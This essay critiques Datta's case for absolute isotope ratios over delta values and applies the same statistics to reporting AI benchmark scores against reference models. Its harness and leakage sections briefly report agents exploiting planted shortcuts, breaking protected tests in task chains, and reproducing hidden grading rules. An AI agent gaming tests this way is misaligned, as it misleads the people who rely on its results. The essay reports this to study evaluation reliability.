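A chemist testing whether the sample differs from VSMOW gets the same answer with delta values as with absolute ratios. On the delta scale, the sample is 1.54‰ from the standard and the results have a standard deviation of 0.27‰, so the difference is 5.7 standard deviations. In absolute ratios, the difference is 0.24 per million and the standard deviation is 0.042 per million, which is also 5.7 standard deviations.

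In the 2014 paper, Datta calculates that laboratory 1's absolute ratio is 0.173% above the standard's, and accepts this as a more or less accurate picture of the true difference of 0.154%. But 0.173% is the same number as laboratory 1's delta value, 1.73‰, which Datta rejects because it is 12.4% too high.

Temperature scales illustrate the mistake. If a thermometer reads 1 degree too high in water at 2 °C, the error is 50% of the Celsius value but only 0.4% of the value in kelvin, even though converting to kelvin doesn't make the thermometer more accurate.

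A small percentage can also represent a large disagreement. In the 2011 paper, Datta calculates an oxygen result from one set of readings by three calibration methods. The three results scatter by 41.3% as delta values and by 0.72% as absolute ratios, and Datta takes this as proof that the absolute ratios compare better. But 0.72% is 7.2‰, which is a serious disagreement in a field that reports results to hundredths of a per mil.

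The percentage rule would also favour badly chosen standards. Datta notes that delta values would have small percentage errors if the standard were very different from every sample, for example a material highly enriched in heavy hydrogen. Datta dismisses the idea as unworkable because the differences would then be larger than the samples' own ratios. But by percentage error, the paper's own measure, such a standard would be an improvement even if every reading were as noisy as before.

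The percentage error of a difference is sometimes the right figure. If a chemist wants to know how many times further from VSMOW one sample is than another, a 17.5% error in one of the distances matters. Publishing the absolute ratio would not help, because the chemist would have to subtract the standard's ratio to get the distance, which would still have a 17.5% error.

### Where the absolute ratios come from

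The laboratories in the example never measure an absolute ratio directly. They measure a delta value and then calculate

S = D·(1 + δ).

This adds a constant and multiplies by another, so it can't remove any measurement error. By the definitions used here for AI models, it is relative reporting in different units. An AI lab's absolute score, by contrast, is a direct reading that includes the lab effect, like the uncorrected reading of a mass spectrometer in isotope chemistry.

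The 2015 paper contains a test of direct readings. Datta makes up five pairs of readings for each of two laboratories, which both measure a hydrogen sample and a reference material. Laboratory 1's readings are all within 0.02% of the true values. Laboratory 2 has a bias of about −0.09% that affects sample and reference alike, and its readings are up to 0.12% too low.

The two laboratories' average direct readings of the sample differ by 0.93‰, but the averages differ by only about 0.01‰ when each laboratory first divides its sample readings by its reference readings. The largest error in the ratio is 0.034% for laboratory 1 and 0.036% for laboratory 2, although laboratory 2's readings are up to six times as far off. The example is artificial, and the bias cancels so well because the example gives both materials nearly the same bias. But it shows, as Datta says, why chemists measure against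 a standard.

The error rule in all three papers does not account for this cancellation. It defines uncertainty as the largest possible error and adds up the largest errors of all the inputs, so two readings that may each be off by 0.12% give a ratio that may be off by 0.24%. The law of propagation would subtract the covariance that a shared bias creates. Datta concedes that the sum is too large when the bias is shared, and advises laboratories to determine the ratio's error from their results instead. However, the papers still use the sum to rank calibration methods.

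Vogl and colleagues include the covariance. For repeated measurements they give

u(δ) = (1 + δ)·√[(u(r₁)/r₁)² + (u(r₂)/r₂)² − 2·u(r₁, r₂)/(r₁·r₂)],

where r₁ and r₂ are the average readings of the sample and the standard, and u(r₁, r₂) is their covariance. To estimate the covariance, a laboratory pairs each sample reading with the average of the standard readings just before and after it, so that slow drift in the instrument affects both members of the pair. Nothing in this formula becomes large when the sample resembles the standard. The factor 1 + δ is then close to 1, and the uncertainty of the delta value is about the same as the relative uncertainty of the ratio r₁/r₂.

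### The disputed two-standard formula

Datta also claims that the usual formula for calibrating with two standards is invalid. The formula is

δ(sample) = δ₁ + (δ₂ − δ₁)·(w − w₁)/(w₂ − w₁).

In these papers the readings w, w₁ and w₂ are themselves delta values, measured against a working reference W that the laboratory keeps for daily use. The assigned values δ₁ and δ₂ are relative to the international standard D. If A₁ and A₂ are the absolute ratios of the two calibration standards, the definitions give

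- w − w₁ = (S − A₁)/W
- w₂ − w₁ = (A₂ − A₁)/W
- δ₂ − δ₁ = (A₂ − A₁)/D

In the formula, W and A₂ − A₁ cancel, which leaves

δ(sample) = A₁/D − 1 + (S − A₁)/D = S/D − 1.

This is the definition of the delta value, so the formula is exact.

Datta came close to this result in 2011. That paper shows that the formula is valid if (A₁/W)·(A₂/D) equals (A₁/D)·(A₂/W), and grants that the products are equal when written out in the individual ratios. It then rejects the formula because A₁/D and A₂/D are constants, while laboratories have to measure A₁/W and A₂/W. But measured values contain errors in every calibration formula, including the ones the paper recommends.

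The numbers in the 2014 paper confirm the algebra. The sample is a reference material with a known delta value of −0.10033, or −100.33‰. The standards NBS-1 and NBS-1A have assigned values of −0.0476 and −0.1833, and the error-free readings are 0.11033 for the sample, 0.17541 for NBS-1 and 0.00794 for NBS-1A. The formula returns

−0.0476 − 0.1357·(0.11033 − 0.17541)/(0.00794 − 0.17541) = −0.1003,

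and with all the decimals that Datta gives, it returns −0.10033.

The paper replaces the usual formula with another:

1 + δ(sample) = (1 + w)·(δ₂ − δ₁)/(w₂ − w₁)

This is also exact if the inputs are free of error, but it amplifies any errors they contain. It uses only the distance between the two standards, not their positions on the scale. The sample's ratio is 6.6 times that distance, so an error in the distance becomes 6.6 times as large in the ratio. If the distance is wrong by 1%, the ratio is also wrong by 1%, which shifts the delta value by about 9‰. The usual formula starts from one of the standards and only has to cover the gap between that standard and the sample.

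The table gives the error in the sample's delta value when each reading is off by 1% in the directions Datta chose. The figure for the usual formula comes from putting the same readings into that formula.

| Calibration method | Error in the delta value |
|---|---|
| Working reference with an exactly known value | 0.9% |
| One standard, NBS-1A | 1.0% |
| Two standards, usual formula | 1.7% |
| One standard, NBS-1 | 2.2% |
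| Two standards, Datta's formula | 10.8% |

The claim that every added standard makes the result worse therefore depends on the paper's own formula. With the usual formula, using two standards gives a better result than NBS-1 alone but a worse one than NBS-1A alone.

NBS-1A does so well because each error is assumed to be 1% of the reading. Its composition is close to that of the working reference, so its reading is small and its error is only 0.08‰, compared with 1.75‰ for NBS-1. Instrument noise need not shrink with the reading. If all three readings have an independent standard uncertainty of 1‰, the law of propagation of uncertainty gives a standard uncertainty of 1.0‰ with both standards, 1.1‰ with NBS-1 alone and 1.2‰ with NBS-1A alone. The working reference alone would give 0.8‰, but only because the calculation treats its value against VSMOW as exact, when in practice someone has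 to measure that value.

A second standard can also reveal a problem that would go unnoticed with only one. The 2011 paper uses carbon dioxide readings published by Verkouteren and Lee. For molecules of mass 45, the two standards differ by 25.6‰ in the readings, but their assigned values differ by 35.9‰. Calibrating the sample with the first standard gives −11.4‰, calibrating it with the second gives −21.9‰, and the two-standard formula gives −14.4‰. Either something compressed the scale or one of the numbers is wrong, and a laboratory with only one standard would have noticed neither. Datta takes −11.4‰ as correct and calls results from the two-standard formula fictitious.

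Experience with the carbon scale is also evidence against the claim. Besides the better agreement between measurements that Coplen and colleagues found, *New guidelines for δ13C measurements* (2006) reports that a second anchor reduced the uncertainties of other reference materials' values, in some cases by a factor of two or more. Some of that precision was misleading because the second anchor, LSVEC, was unstable. But chemists did not return to a single standard when they gave up LSVEC. According to *Carbon Isotope Materials*, a page from the international commission on isotope abundances (CIAAW), laboratories must still calibrate carbon measurements with at least two suitable reference materials.

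### How well chemists know the absolute ratios

A laboratory needs the absolute ratio of the standard to turn a delta value into an absolute ratio. Datta treats the standard's ratio as known. The accepted hydrogen ratio for VSMOW, 155.76 per million, has a stated uncertainty of about 0.05 per million, or 0.3‰. That is slightly more than the 0.27‰ scatter between the two laboratories in the example.

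The uncertainty is a bigger problem for carbon, because carbon delta values are more precise. *The isotopic composition of VPDB*, a notice from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), now recommends a ratio of 0.011113 for the zero point of the carbon scale. This ratio is a consensus of ten studies published between 1990 and 2024, and its 95% uncertainty is 0.000022, or 2‰. The standard uncertainty is therefore about 1‰, roughly fifty times the 0.02‰ uncertainty in the delta value of the carbon standard IAEA-603.

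*Re-determination of R(13C/12C) for Vienna Peedee belemnite (VPDB)* improves on the consensus value with measurements calibrated using weighed mixtures of two kinds of glucose, one enriched in carbon-12 and the other in carbon-13. It reports a ratio of 0.0111105, with a standard uncertainty of 0.19‰. Even with this value, converting a delta value with an uncertainty of 0.02‰ to an absolute ratio makes the uncertainty about ten times as large.

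If two laboratories convert with the same value for the standard, any error in that value shifts both absolute ratios by the same proportion, so the ratios agree as well as the delta values do. If they use different values, they create a disagreement that was not in the measurements. The 2011 paper converts with 0.0112372, which is 11‰ higher than the value IUPAC now recommends. If two laboratories both measure a reference oil at −30.03‰, but one converts with the 2011 constant and the other with IUPAC's, their absolute ratios will be 0.01090 and 0.01078, a gap of 11‰. Revising the constant does not change the delta value.

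Vogl and colleagues take the opposite view to Datta. They write that delta measurements are easier than absolute ones and have lower uncertainties, because the correction factors for the instrument cancel. A careful laboratory can measure deltas with an expanded uncertainty (usually two standard uncertainties) of 0.05‰ to 0.1‰. They think absolute ratios would be the perfect tool for tracing where materials come from, but hardly any reference materials have absolute ratios known well enough to resolve natural differences. If such materials became common, absolute ratios would have an advantage, since they would not depend on one powder or water that can run out or change.

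### A model one point above its reference

The percentage fallacy is easy to repeat with benchmark scores. Suppose two labs agree that a reference model scores 70%, and both test the same new model. One gets 71.4% and the other 70.6%, so they report leads of 1.4 and 0.6 points. The standard deviation of the two results is 0.57 points, which is 57% of the average lead but only 0.8% of the average score.

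The labs differ by 0.8 points in both the absolute score and the lead, and the evidence that the new model beats the reference is equally weak in both forms. By Datta's reasoning, the absolute score would be 71 times more accurate than the lead, but the "0.8% error" a buyer sees beside the score and the "57% error" beside the lead describe the same measurement.

The percentage error of an absolute benchmark score depends on an arbitrary choice between reporting correct and incorrect answers. The new model answers 71% of the questions correctly and 29% incorrectly, so the error of 0.57 points is 0.8% of the first figure and 2% of the second. The contrast can be much greater in safety testing. If a model has a violation rate of 2% with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 points, the relative uncertainty is 25%. If the same result is reported as 98% safe answers, the relative uncertainty is 0.5%.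 A lab should therefore state the uncertainty of a score or a lead in percentage points.

Datta is right that small differences make poor denominators. Suppose a developer announces that its lead over the reference model has doubled from 1 point to 2, and each lead has an independent standard uncertainty of 1 point. The measured increase is 1 point with a standard uncertainty of 1.4 points, so the lead may not have grown at all, even though "doubled" implies that it has.

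The papers are also right that converting from one reference to another adds the error in the link between them, as in Vogl and colleagues' magnesium example.

A third sound point is that a reference close to the sample helps. In the 2014 calculations, replacing GISP as the working reference with an Antarctic water far from the sample in composition raises the error in the delta value from 0.9% to 3.3%. That result follows from assuming that errors are proportional to the readings. Datta gives a better reason in 2015, which is that an instrument distorts similar materials in similar ways, so more of the distortion cancels. For AI models, choosing a reference with a similar score may not be enough, because two models can both score 70% and still react differently to a lab's prompts and tools.

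## What a reference model cancels when one lab tests both models

A lab can run its new model and the reference model on the same questions, with the same prompts, tools and grading. This is the closest equivalent in AI evaluation to measuring a sample and a standard on one instrument. Subtracting one score from the other then removes all of the lab effect and part of the sampling errors, but not the lab-by-model effects.

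### The one-half condition

How much of the sampling error cancels depends on its correlation ρ between the two models. With N for the new model and R for the reference, the rule for a difference gives

u²(difference) = σ_N² + σ_R² − 2ρ·σ_N·σ_R

The usual citation for this paired comparison in AI evaluation is Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, though the statistics are much older. Miller argued that labs could get the extra precision without extra testing, since they already run their models on the same questions.

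If both scores have the same sampling error σ, the new model's score has a variance of σ² and the difference has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ). The difference is therefore less noisy than the score only if the correlation ρ exceeds one half. At lower correlations, the reference model adds more noise than the shared questions remove.

That condition covers sampling error alone. With the other parts of the reading included, a single score has a variance of τ² + ω² + σ², and the difference has 2ω² + 2σ²(1 − ρ), if the lab-by-model effects are independent. The difference then has the smaller total error whenever

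τ² > ω² + (1 − 2ρ)·σ²

If σ is 2 points, ω is 1 point and ρ is 0.4, the right-hand side is 1.8, so the difference is the better choice when the lab effect has a standard deviation above about 1.3 points.

### An example with 500 questions

Suppose the new model answers 70% of 500 questions correctly and the reference model 65%. The lab has kept the results for each question:

| | Reference right | Reference wrong | Total |
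|---|---|---|---|
| New model right | 290 | 60 | 350 |
| New model wrong | 35 | 115 | 150 |
| Total | 325 | 175 | 500 |

The lead is (60 − 35)/500, or 5 points. Its standard error depends on the share of questions that only the new model gets right (0.12) and the share that only the reference gets right (0.07):

√[(0.12 + 0.07 − 0.05²)/500] = 0.019

So the lead is 5 points with a paired standard error of 1.9, which puts it 2.6 standard errors from zero. Someone who had only the two percentages and treated their errors as independent would combine standard errors of 2.0 and 2.1 points and get 3.0. The lead would then be only 1.7 standard errors from zero, which most statisticians would not accept as evidence of a difference.

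The counts imply a ρ of about 0.57, just above one half, so the lead is slightly less noisy than the new model's own score. If the models had disagreed more often, with the new model alone correct on 95 questions and the reference alone correct on 70, the lead would still be 5 points, but its standard error would be 2.6 points and ρ would be 0.25.

All of this assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that the true standard error of a score was three times the naive one. For these tests, labs should use the version of the paired formula for grouped questions.

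### How strongly models' errors correlate

In practice, ρ is close to 0.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question. On many benchmarks, the difference between two models of similar accuracy had about the same variance as one model's score, as expected when ρ = 0.5.

Wang explains this by splitting sampling error into data noise, which comes from the questions the benchmark happens to contain, and prediction noise, which comes from the randomness of a model's answers to a given question. Two models can share only the data noise. Wang's data fit a simple theory in which a model's chance of success varies from question to question according to a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's average accuracy. Under that theory, each kind of noise accounts for half of a score's variance, so two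 models with identical chances on every question would have a ρ of exactly 0.5.

A lab can reduce this limit by having both models answer each question several times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to reach statistical significance without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. Averaging helps this much because prediction noise usually exceeds data noise once the comparison is paired. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the results may differ for other kinds of evaluation.

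Two studies give correlations for particular sets of models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested up to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tested six small, older models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. That paper's standard errors imply the correlations in the last row. The right-hand column assumes that both models have the same sampling error.

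| Models and test | ρ | Error of a difference, relative to one score |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, 67 models, MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Chen, 15 models, mix of four easier tests | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Chen, 15 models, MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 1.11 |
| Chen, 18 models, competitive programming | 0.27 | 1.21 |
| Chen, 52 models, GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 0.25 | 1.22 |
| Mandujano Reyes, 6 models, MMLU-Pro | 0.26 to 0.50 | 1.22 to 1.00 |

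Only the first row is above one half. On most of these tests, a lead over a reference model is somewhat noisier than the model's own score, but by much less than the factor of 1.41 that independent errors would give. Guessing may explain some of the low values in the last row. Those models answered only 24% to 29% of questions correctly, and Wang found that models near chance on multiple-choice tests have nearly independent errors.

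Even separate sets of answers from the same model don't correlate perfectly. In one of Chen's experiments, their correlation was 0.80. Chen also reports a correlation of 0.78 between different models on MATH-500, but this is a tetrachoric correlation, which describes hidden continuous variables behind the right and wrong answers, so it doesn't belong in the formula for a difference.

A gap in ability also limits ρ. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the highest correlation that two error rates allow. For a new model at 90% and a reference at 50%, it is one third, because the new model must be right and the reference wrong on at least 40% of all questions. A weak old reference therefore cancels little of the noise. This hardly matters when the lead is 40 points, but it does matter if the lab wants to track small improvements between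 successive models, each measured against the same old reference.

Pairing also doesn't correct for making many comparisons. In Mandujano Reyes's data, 5 of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly when tested one at a time, but only 3 did after a correction for the number of tests. A lab that tries several reference models and publishes its largest lead needs a similar correction.

### Leaked questions

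Comparing against a reference model does not cancel an error that affects only one of the two models, however high ρ is. If the test questions were in the new model's training data but not in the reference's, the new model can recall answers instead of working them out, and its lead over the reference grows by the full amount that recall adds to its score.

Leakage that all models share is much less of a problem. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) ranked 47 older public models by their scores on original test questions and again by their scores on paraphrases of them. The two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.997). But models deliberately trained on the test questions gained about 19 points on the original wording relative to the paraphrases. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection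 in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that adding six benchmarks to one model's training data raised its average score on them by 10.8 points over a clean baseline.

Some of the newest models differ greatly in how much of the benchmarks they have seen. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models (models that have not yet been fine-tuned). The experimenters gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, let it keep writing after its answer, and checked whether it reproduced other test questions word for word with their official answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval in this way, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. ERNIE led DeepSeek by an average of 7.2 points over 20 benchmarks, but trailed by 7.9 when every leaked question was marked wrong. ERNIE could presumably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them, so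 the true gap probably lies between these two figures.

The same paper includes a case where most of the inflation cancelled. When the experimenters switched from 89 familiar coding tasks to slightly modified versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 15.8 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 13.3. Both models' absolute scores on the familiar tasks poorly predicted their performance on the modified ones, but Kimi's lead shrank only from 8.0 points to 5.5.

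A lab's own previous model can be a misleading reference. On the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro's outputs included hidden grading rules that were not in its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 task for its predecessor, Kimi K3. If the rules entered the training data between the two versions, some of the apparent progress comes from recalling them.

### A setup that suits one model

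AI agents work inside a harness, or scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools, manages its context and decides when to stop. Running both models in the same harness cancels the effects it has on both, and Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, consider comparisons between models valid when the harness is the same. They found that changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, mostly within the noise. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the harness explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run solved its task, and the model explained 2.7%. Measured by standard deviation, differences between harnesses were therefore about a third as large as those between models.

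But a shared harness can still suit one model better, and subtracting the reference model's score can't remove that advantage. The research group Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), harnesses affect the pass rate in particular pairings of model and harness, and the direction of the effect depends on the model.

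Reporting scores relative to a reference model can even make the effect of the harness larger. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often agents exploit shortcuts planted in their tasks. When two models were moved from their native harnesses to a shared one, the rate rose by 4.7 points for GPT-5.4 and fell by 4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither change was statistically significant, but if both were real, the gap between the models would have changed by 8.9 points, about twice as much as either rate. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives a clearer example of a harness effect. GLM-5.3-Flash broke protected tests in 26% of task chains under one harness and in 36% to 62% under others, though the paper treats this model as an exception.

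Tuning a harness can greatly change its score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites one that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. If a lab spends weeks fitting its tools to its own model and then runs the reference model with the same tools, its lead includes the benefit of the fitting, even though both models used the same setup. Epoch AI recommends a standardized scaffold for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do.

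### A judge from the same family

When an AI model grades the answers, the lead can include its preferences. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open-weight families compare answers written by models from those same families, in 9,312 judgements. A judge may prefer its relatives simply because they write better answers. The team therefore held the answering family fixed and compared the support it got from different judges. (*Play Favorites* (2025) separates bias from quality too, with the help of independent reference scores.)

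Judges gave their own model family 3.4 to 8.4 points more support than the other judges gave it, with an average of 6.7. Adjusting for human verdicts on the same answers barely changed the result. A difference of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in a top ten from AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard of win rates. The four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) are old, and newer judges may be more or less biased.

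Much of a judge model's favouritism towards its own family should cancel when the new model and the reference both belong to that family, but it does not cancel when the new model is compared with another company's model.

### An old score instead of a new run

A lab can save money by copying the reference model's score from an earlier report. If both models answered the same questions, their sampling errors are still correlated. But without the reference model's answers to each question, the lab can't calculate the correlation and has to use the unpaired formula. In the 500-question example, the lab would then report an error of 3.0 points instead of 1.9.

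It is probably worse that the lab effect no longer cancels, since a lab's setup changes over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes a significant scaffold upgrade in February 2026, so scores from before and after it are not directly comparable. The set of questions can change too. Epoch AI runs 484 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and OpenAI ran only 477 for its models o3 and o4-mini. A score of 70% on 477 problems could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how the model would have done on the missing 23. Leakage can also grow between the two runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated.

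These are reasons to expect errors from copied scores, but direct studies measuring those errors seem to be lacking. Like an error in the assigned value on a reference material's certificate, any error in a copied score carries into every lead calculated from it, and rerunning the new model doesn't remove it.

### References from the same family

Models from one family often share training data or a common ancestor, so they tend to fail on the same questions. In Chen's tests of 15 models, ρ averaged 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on the easier mix. On MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. In Mandujano Reyes's data, only Yi-6B and its own chat version reached a ρ of 0.5. Choosing a reference model from the same family therefore improves precision only modestly. If each score has a sampling error of 2 points, raising ρ from 0.46 to 0.53 reduces the error of the difference between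 the scores from 2.1 points to 1.9.

The drawback is that related models also share faults, which the difference between their scores doesn't show. In the 500-question example, the lead and its standard error depend only on the 95 questions on which the models disagree. If both models had failed 315 of the other questions instead of 115, the leading model would have scored only 30%, but the lab would still report a lead of 5 points with a standard error of 1.9.

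Shared faults are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question on its test picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

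Choosing a reference from another family helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge the same claims and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. If p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, the rate of such false agreement is

p₁·p₂ + ρ·√[p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)]

Pairing models across families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% because the first term does not depend on ρ. These figures come from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activations. With a second type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

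All 67 models that Chen tested failed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, and every model tested failed the same 10 of 79 GPQA-Diamond questions when it had to answer without a list of options. A few of these questions may have faulty answer keys. Failures on the rest would not show up in a relative score, whichever model was the reference, but an absolute score counts them as wrong answers.

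## Comparing labs that used different reference models

Lab A tests its new model X and a reference model R1. Lab B tests its new model Y and a reference model R2. Each lab uses its own prompts, tools and grading, so a reader comparing their results has to allow for both setups. The reader wants to estimate X − Y, the difference between the new models' true scores, and how well they can do so depends on what the labs published.

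### The error of each route

Lab A's reading of X is

X + L(A) + W(A, X) + S(A, X),

where L is the lab effect, W the lab-by-model effect and S the sampling error. The other readings have the same form.

If the labs publish absolute scores, the reader subtracts B's reading of Y from A's reading of X. The error of the result is

L(A) − L(B) + W(A, X) − W(B, Y) + S(A, X) − S(B, Y).

The lab effects contribute a variance of 2τ² and the lab-by-model effects contribute 2ω². If both labs used the same questions, all the readings share a part of their sampling error, with variance ρσ², which cancels in any difference between two readings. The rest of each reading's sampling error is independent, with variance (1 − ρ)σ², so two readings contribute 2σ²(1 − ρ).

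Suppose both labs publish leads over the same reference model, and the reader subtracts one lead from the other. L(A) cancels because it appears in both of lab A's readings, and L(B) cancels for the same reason. But the result depends on four readings instead of two, which doubles the other two terms. If the labs used different reference models, the reader also has to add the link, the measured value of R1 − R2, which adds variance λ².

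| What the reader compares | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Absolute scores | 2σ²(1 − ρ) + 2ω² + 2τ² |
| Leads over one shared reference model | 4σ²(1 − ρ) + 4ω² |
| Leads over different reference models, plus a link | 4σ²(1 − ρ) + 4ω² + λ² |

These formulas assume that all readings have the same σ and ω, that every pair of readings has the same ρ, and that the lab effects, the lab-by-model effects and the link error are independent of one another.

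The assumption about ρ slightly overstates the uncertainty when the labs share a reference model. Two sets of answers from one model correlate more strongly than answers from two different models, so more of the reference's sampling error cancels. With σ = 2 points, ω = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the standard uncertainty of the comparison is 3.5 points. It falls to 3.1 if the correlation between the two runs of the reference model is 0.8, the figure Chen found for repeated answers from one model.

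A shared reference removes the lab effects only if both labs ran it themselves. If both copied its score from the same report, subtracting one lead from the other cancels the copied score and leaves the difference between the absolute scores of X and Y, including both lab effects.

Without a link between the two reference models, a lead over one can't be compared with a lead over the other, and more testing of X or Y would not help. Assuming that the reference models are about equally good adds the error in that assumption to the comparison. If the assumption could easily be wrong by 10 points, the comparison has a standard uncertainty of more than 10 points, however carefully the labs worked.

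### The break-even lab effect

Absolute scores give a smaller error than linked leads when

τ² < σ²(1 − ρ) + ω² + λ²/2.

The left side is the error from leaving the lab effects in. Removing them instead adds the error on the right side, which is the extra noise from the reference models plus the error in the link. When the labs share a reference model, λ is zero.

Take σ = 2 points, ρ = 0.5, ω = 1 point and λ = 2 points. The right side is then 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, so the break-even value of τ is √5, or about 2.2 points. The table gives the standard uncertainty of X − Y, in points, for several sizes of lab effect.

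| Lab effect τ | Absolute scores | One shared reference | Different references and a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

A link with λ = 2 is fairly good. If an independent lab tests R1 and R2 side by side once, with the same σ, ρ and ω, the link's standard uncertainty is 2.4 points, and the break-even value of τ rises to 2.4 points.

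Relative reporting does better when the labs use separate samples of questions, as they might if each keeps its test private. Sampling errors then correlate only within a lab. This correlation still reduces the error in each lead but no longer reduces the error in an absolute comparison, so the first term on the right side shrinks to σ²(1 − 2ρ). In the example, that term becomes zero, and the break-even value of τ falls from 2.2 points to 1.7.

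When the labs share their questions, the right side is at least ω². So if a change of lab shifts individual models at least as much as it shifts all models together (ω ≥ τ), absolute scores are the better choice, whatever the sampling error and however good the link. For this choice, the most useful thing to know about a benchmark is therefore how τ compares with ω.

In the opening example, lab A reported a lead of 5 points over R1, and lab B reported a lead of 3 points over R2. Their models' absolute scores were 75% and 78%, so the labs must have measured R1 at 70% and R2 at 75%. Suppose an independent lab tests both reference models and finds R2 ahead by only 1 point, with λ = 2. The linked leads then put A's model ahead of B's by 5 − 3 − 1 = 1 point, with a standard uncertainty of 4.0. The absolute scores put A's model 3 points behind, with a standard uncertainty of 2.8 if τ is 1 and 6.2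 if τ is 4.

The two routes rank the models in opposite orders, and neither result is much more than one standard uncertainty from zero, so the buyer can't tell the models apart on these figures. The gap between the models would have to be 5.7 points with absolute scores and τ = 1, or 8 points with linked leads, to reach two standard uncertainties.

### Lab effects on question-and-answer tests

Labs seem to agree well on simple tests. Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with its own measurements of the same eight models from 2023 to 2025. The published scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch AI's to 2.8 points above, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. (For one of the eight, Mistral Large, the published score came from an outside evaluator whose result the company had endorsed.)

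The gaps have a root mean square of 1.7 points. The gap between two labs' scores for the same model has a variance of 2(τ² + ω²) plus noise, because each score has its own lab effect and lab-by-model effect. Even if none of the gap were noise, √(τ² + ω²) would be only about 1.2 points. This estimate is rough because there are only eight models, and with one model from each developer the data can't separate τ from ω. But on a test this small, σ is nearly 3 points for a model that scores 80%, and Chen's correlation for GPQA Diamond was 0.25. Sampling error alone then brings the right side of the break-even condition to about 6, while τ² is at most 1.4, so absolute scores are clearly the better choice here.

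Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55% ± 3 points over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings, and notes that evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature, so nobody can trace the cause.

Epoch AI's strict answer format also produced a lab-by-model effect. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on these four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%, because it often failed to put its answer in the required format. A lab whose parser accepted more formats would presumably have given Yi a higher score, but given models that follow the required format about the same scores.

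### Lab effects on agent tests

Agents need a harness, and labs use different ones. Studies that run several models in several harnesses can separate τ from ω, because they show how much of a harness's effect all the models share.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest of these grids, with ten models run in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. The results are fairly regular for nine of the models. Across those nine, the harnesses' average scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which estimates τ. The variation left after subtracting model and harness averages has a standard deviation of about 2 points. Some of that is run-to-run noise, since every combination ran only once. Noise and ω are on the same side of the break-even condition, so absolute scores are the better choice however much of the remaining variation is noise. Most of the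 common effect comes from one harness, Nanobot, and the averages of the other six have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points.

The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in the harness OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Goose has no tool for reading text files directly. Other models used the command line instead, but Qwen kept calling a file-reading tool that did not exist.

Qwen would have been a very poor reference model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.0 in OpenCode and 71.5 in Goose. If one lab had used OpenCode and another Goose, their absolute scores for it would have differed by only half a point, but its lead over Qwen would have been 5.9 points at one lab and 45.6 at the other.

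Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, found common and model-specific harness effects of about equal size. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and repeated runs for 18%. The harness mattered more for finding facts in long patient histories, where it accounted for 25% and the interaction for 15%.

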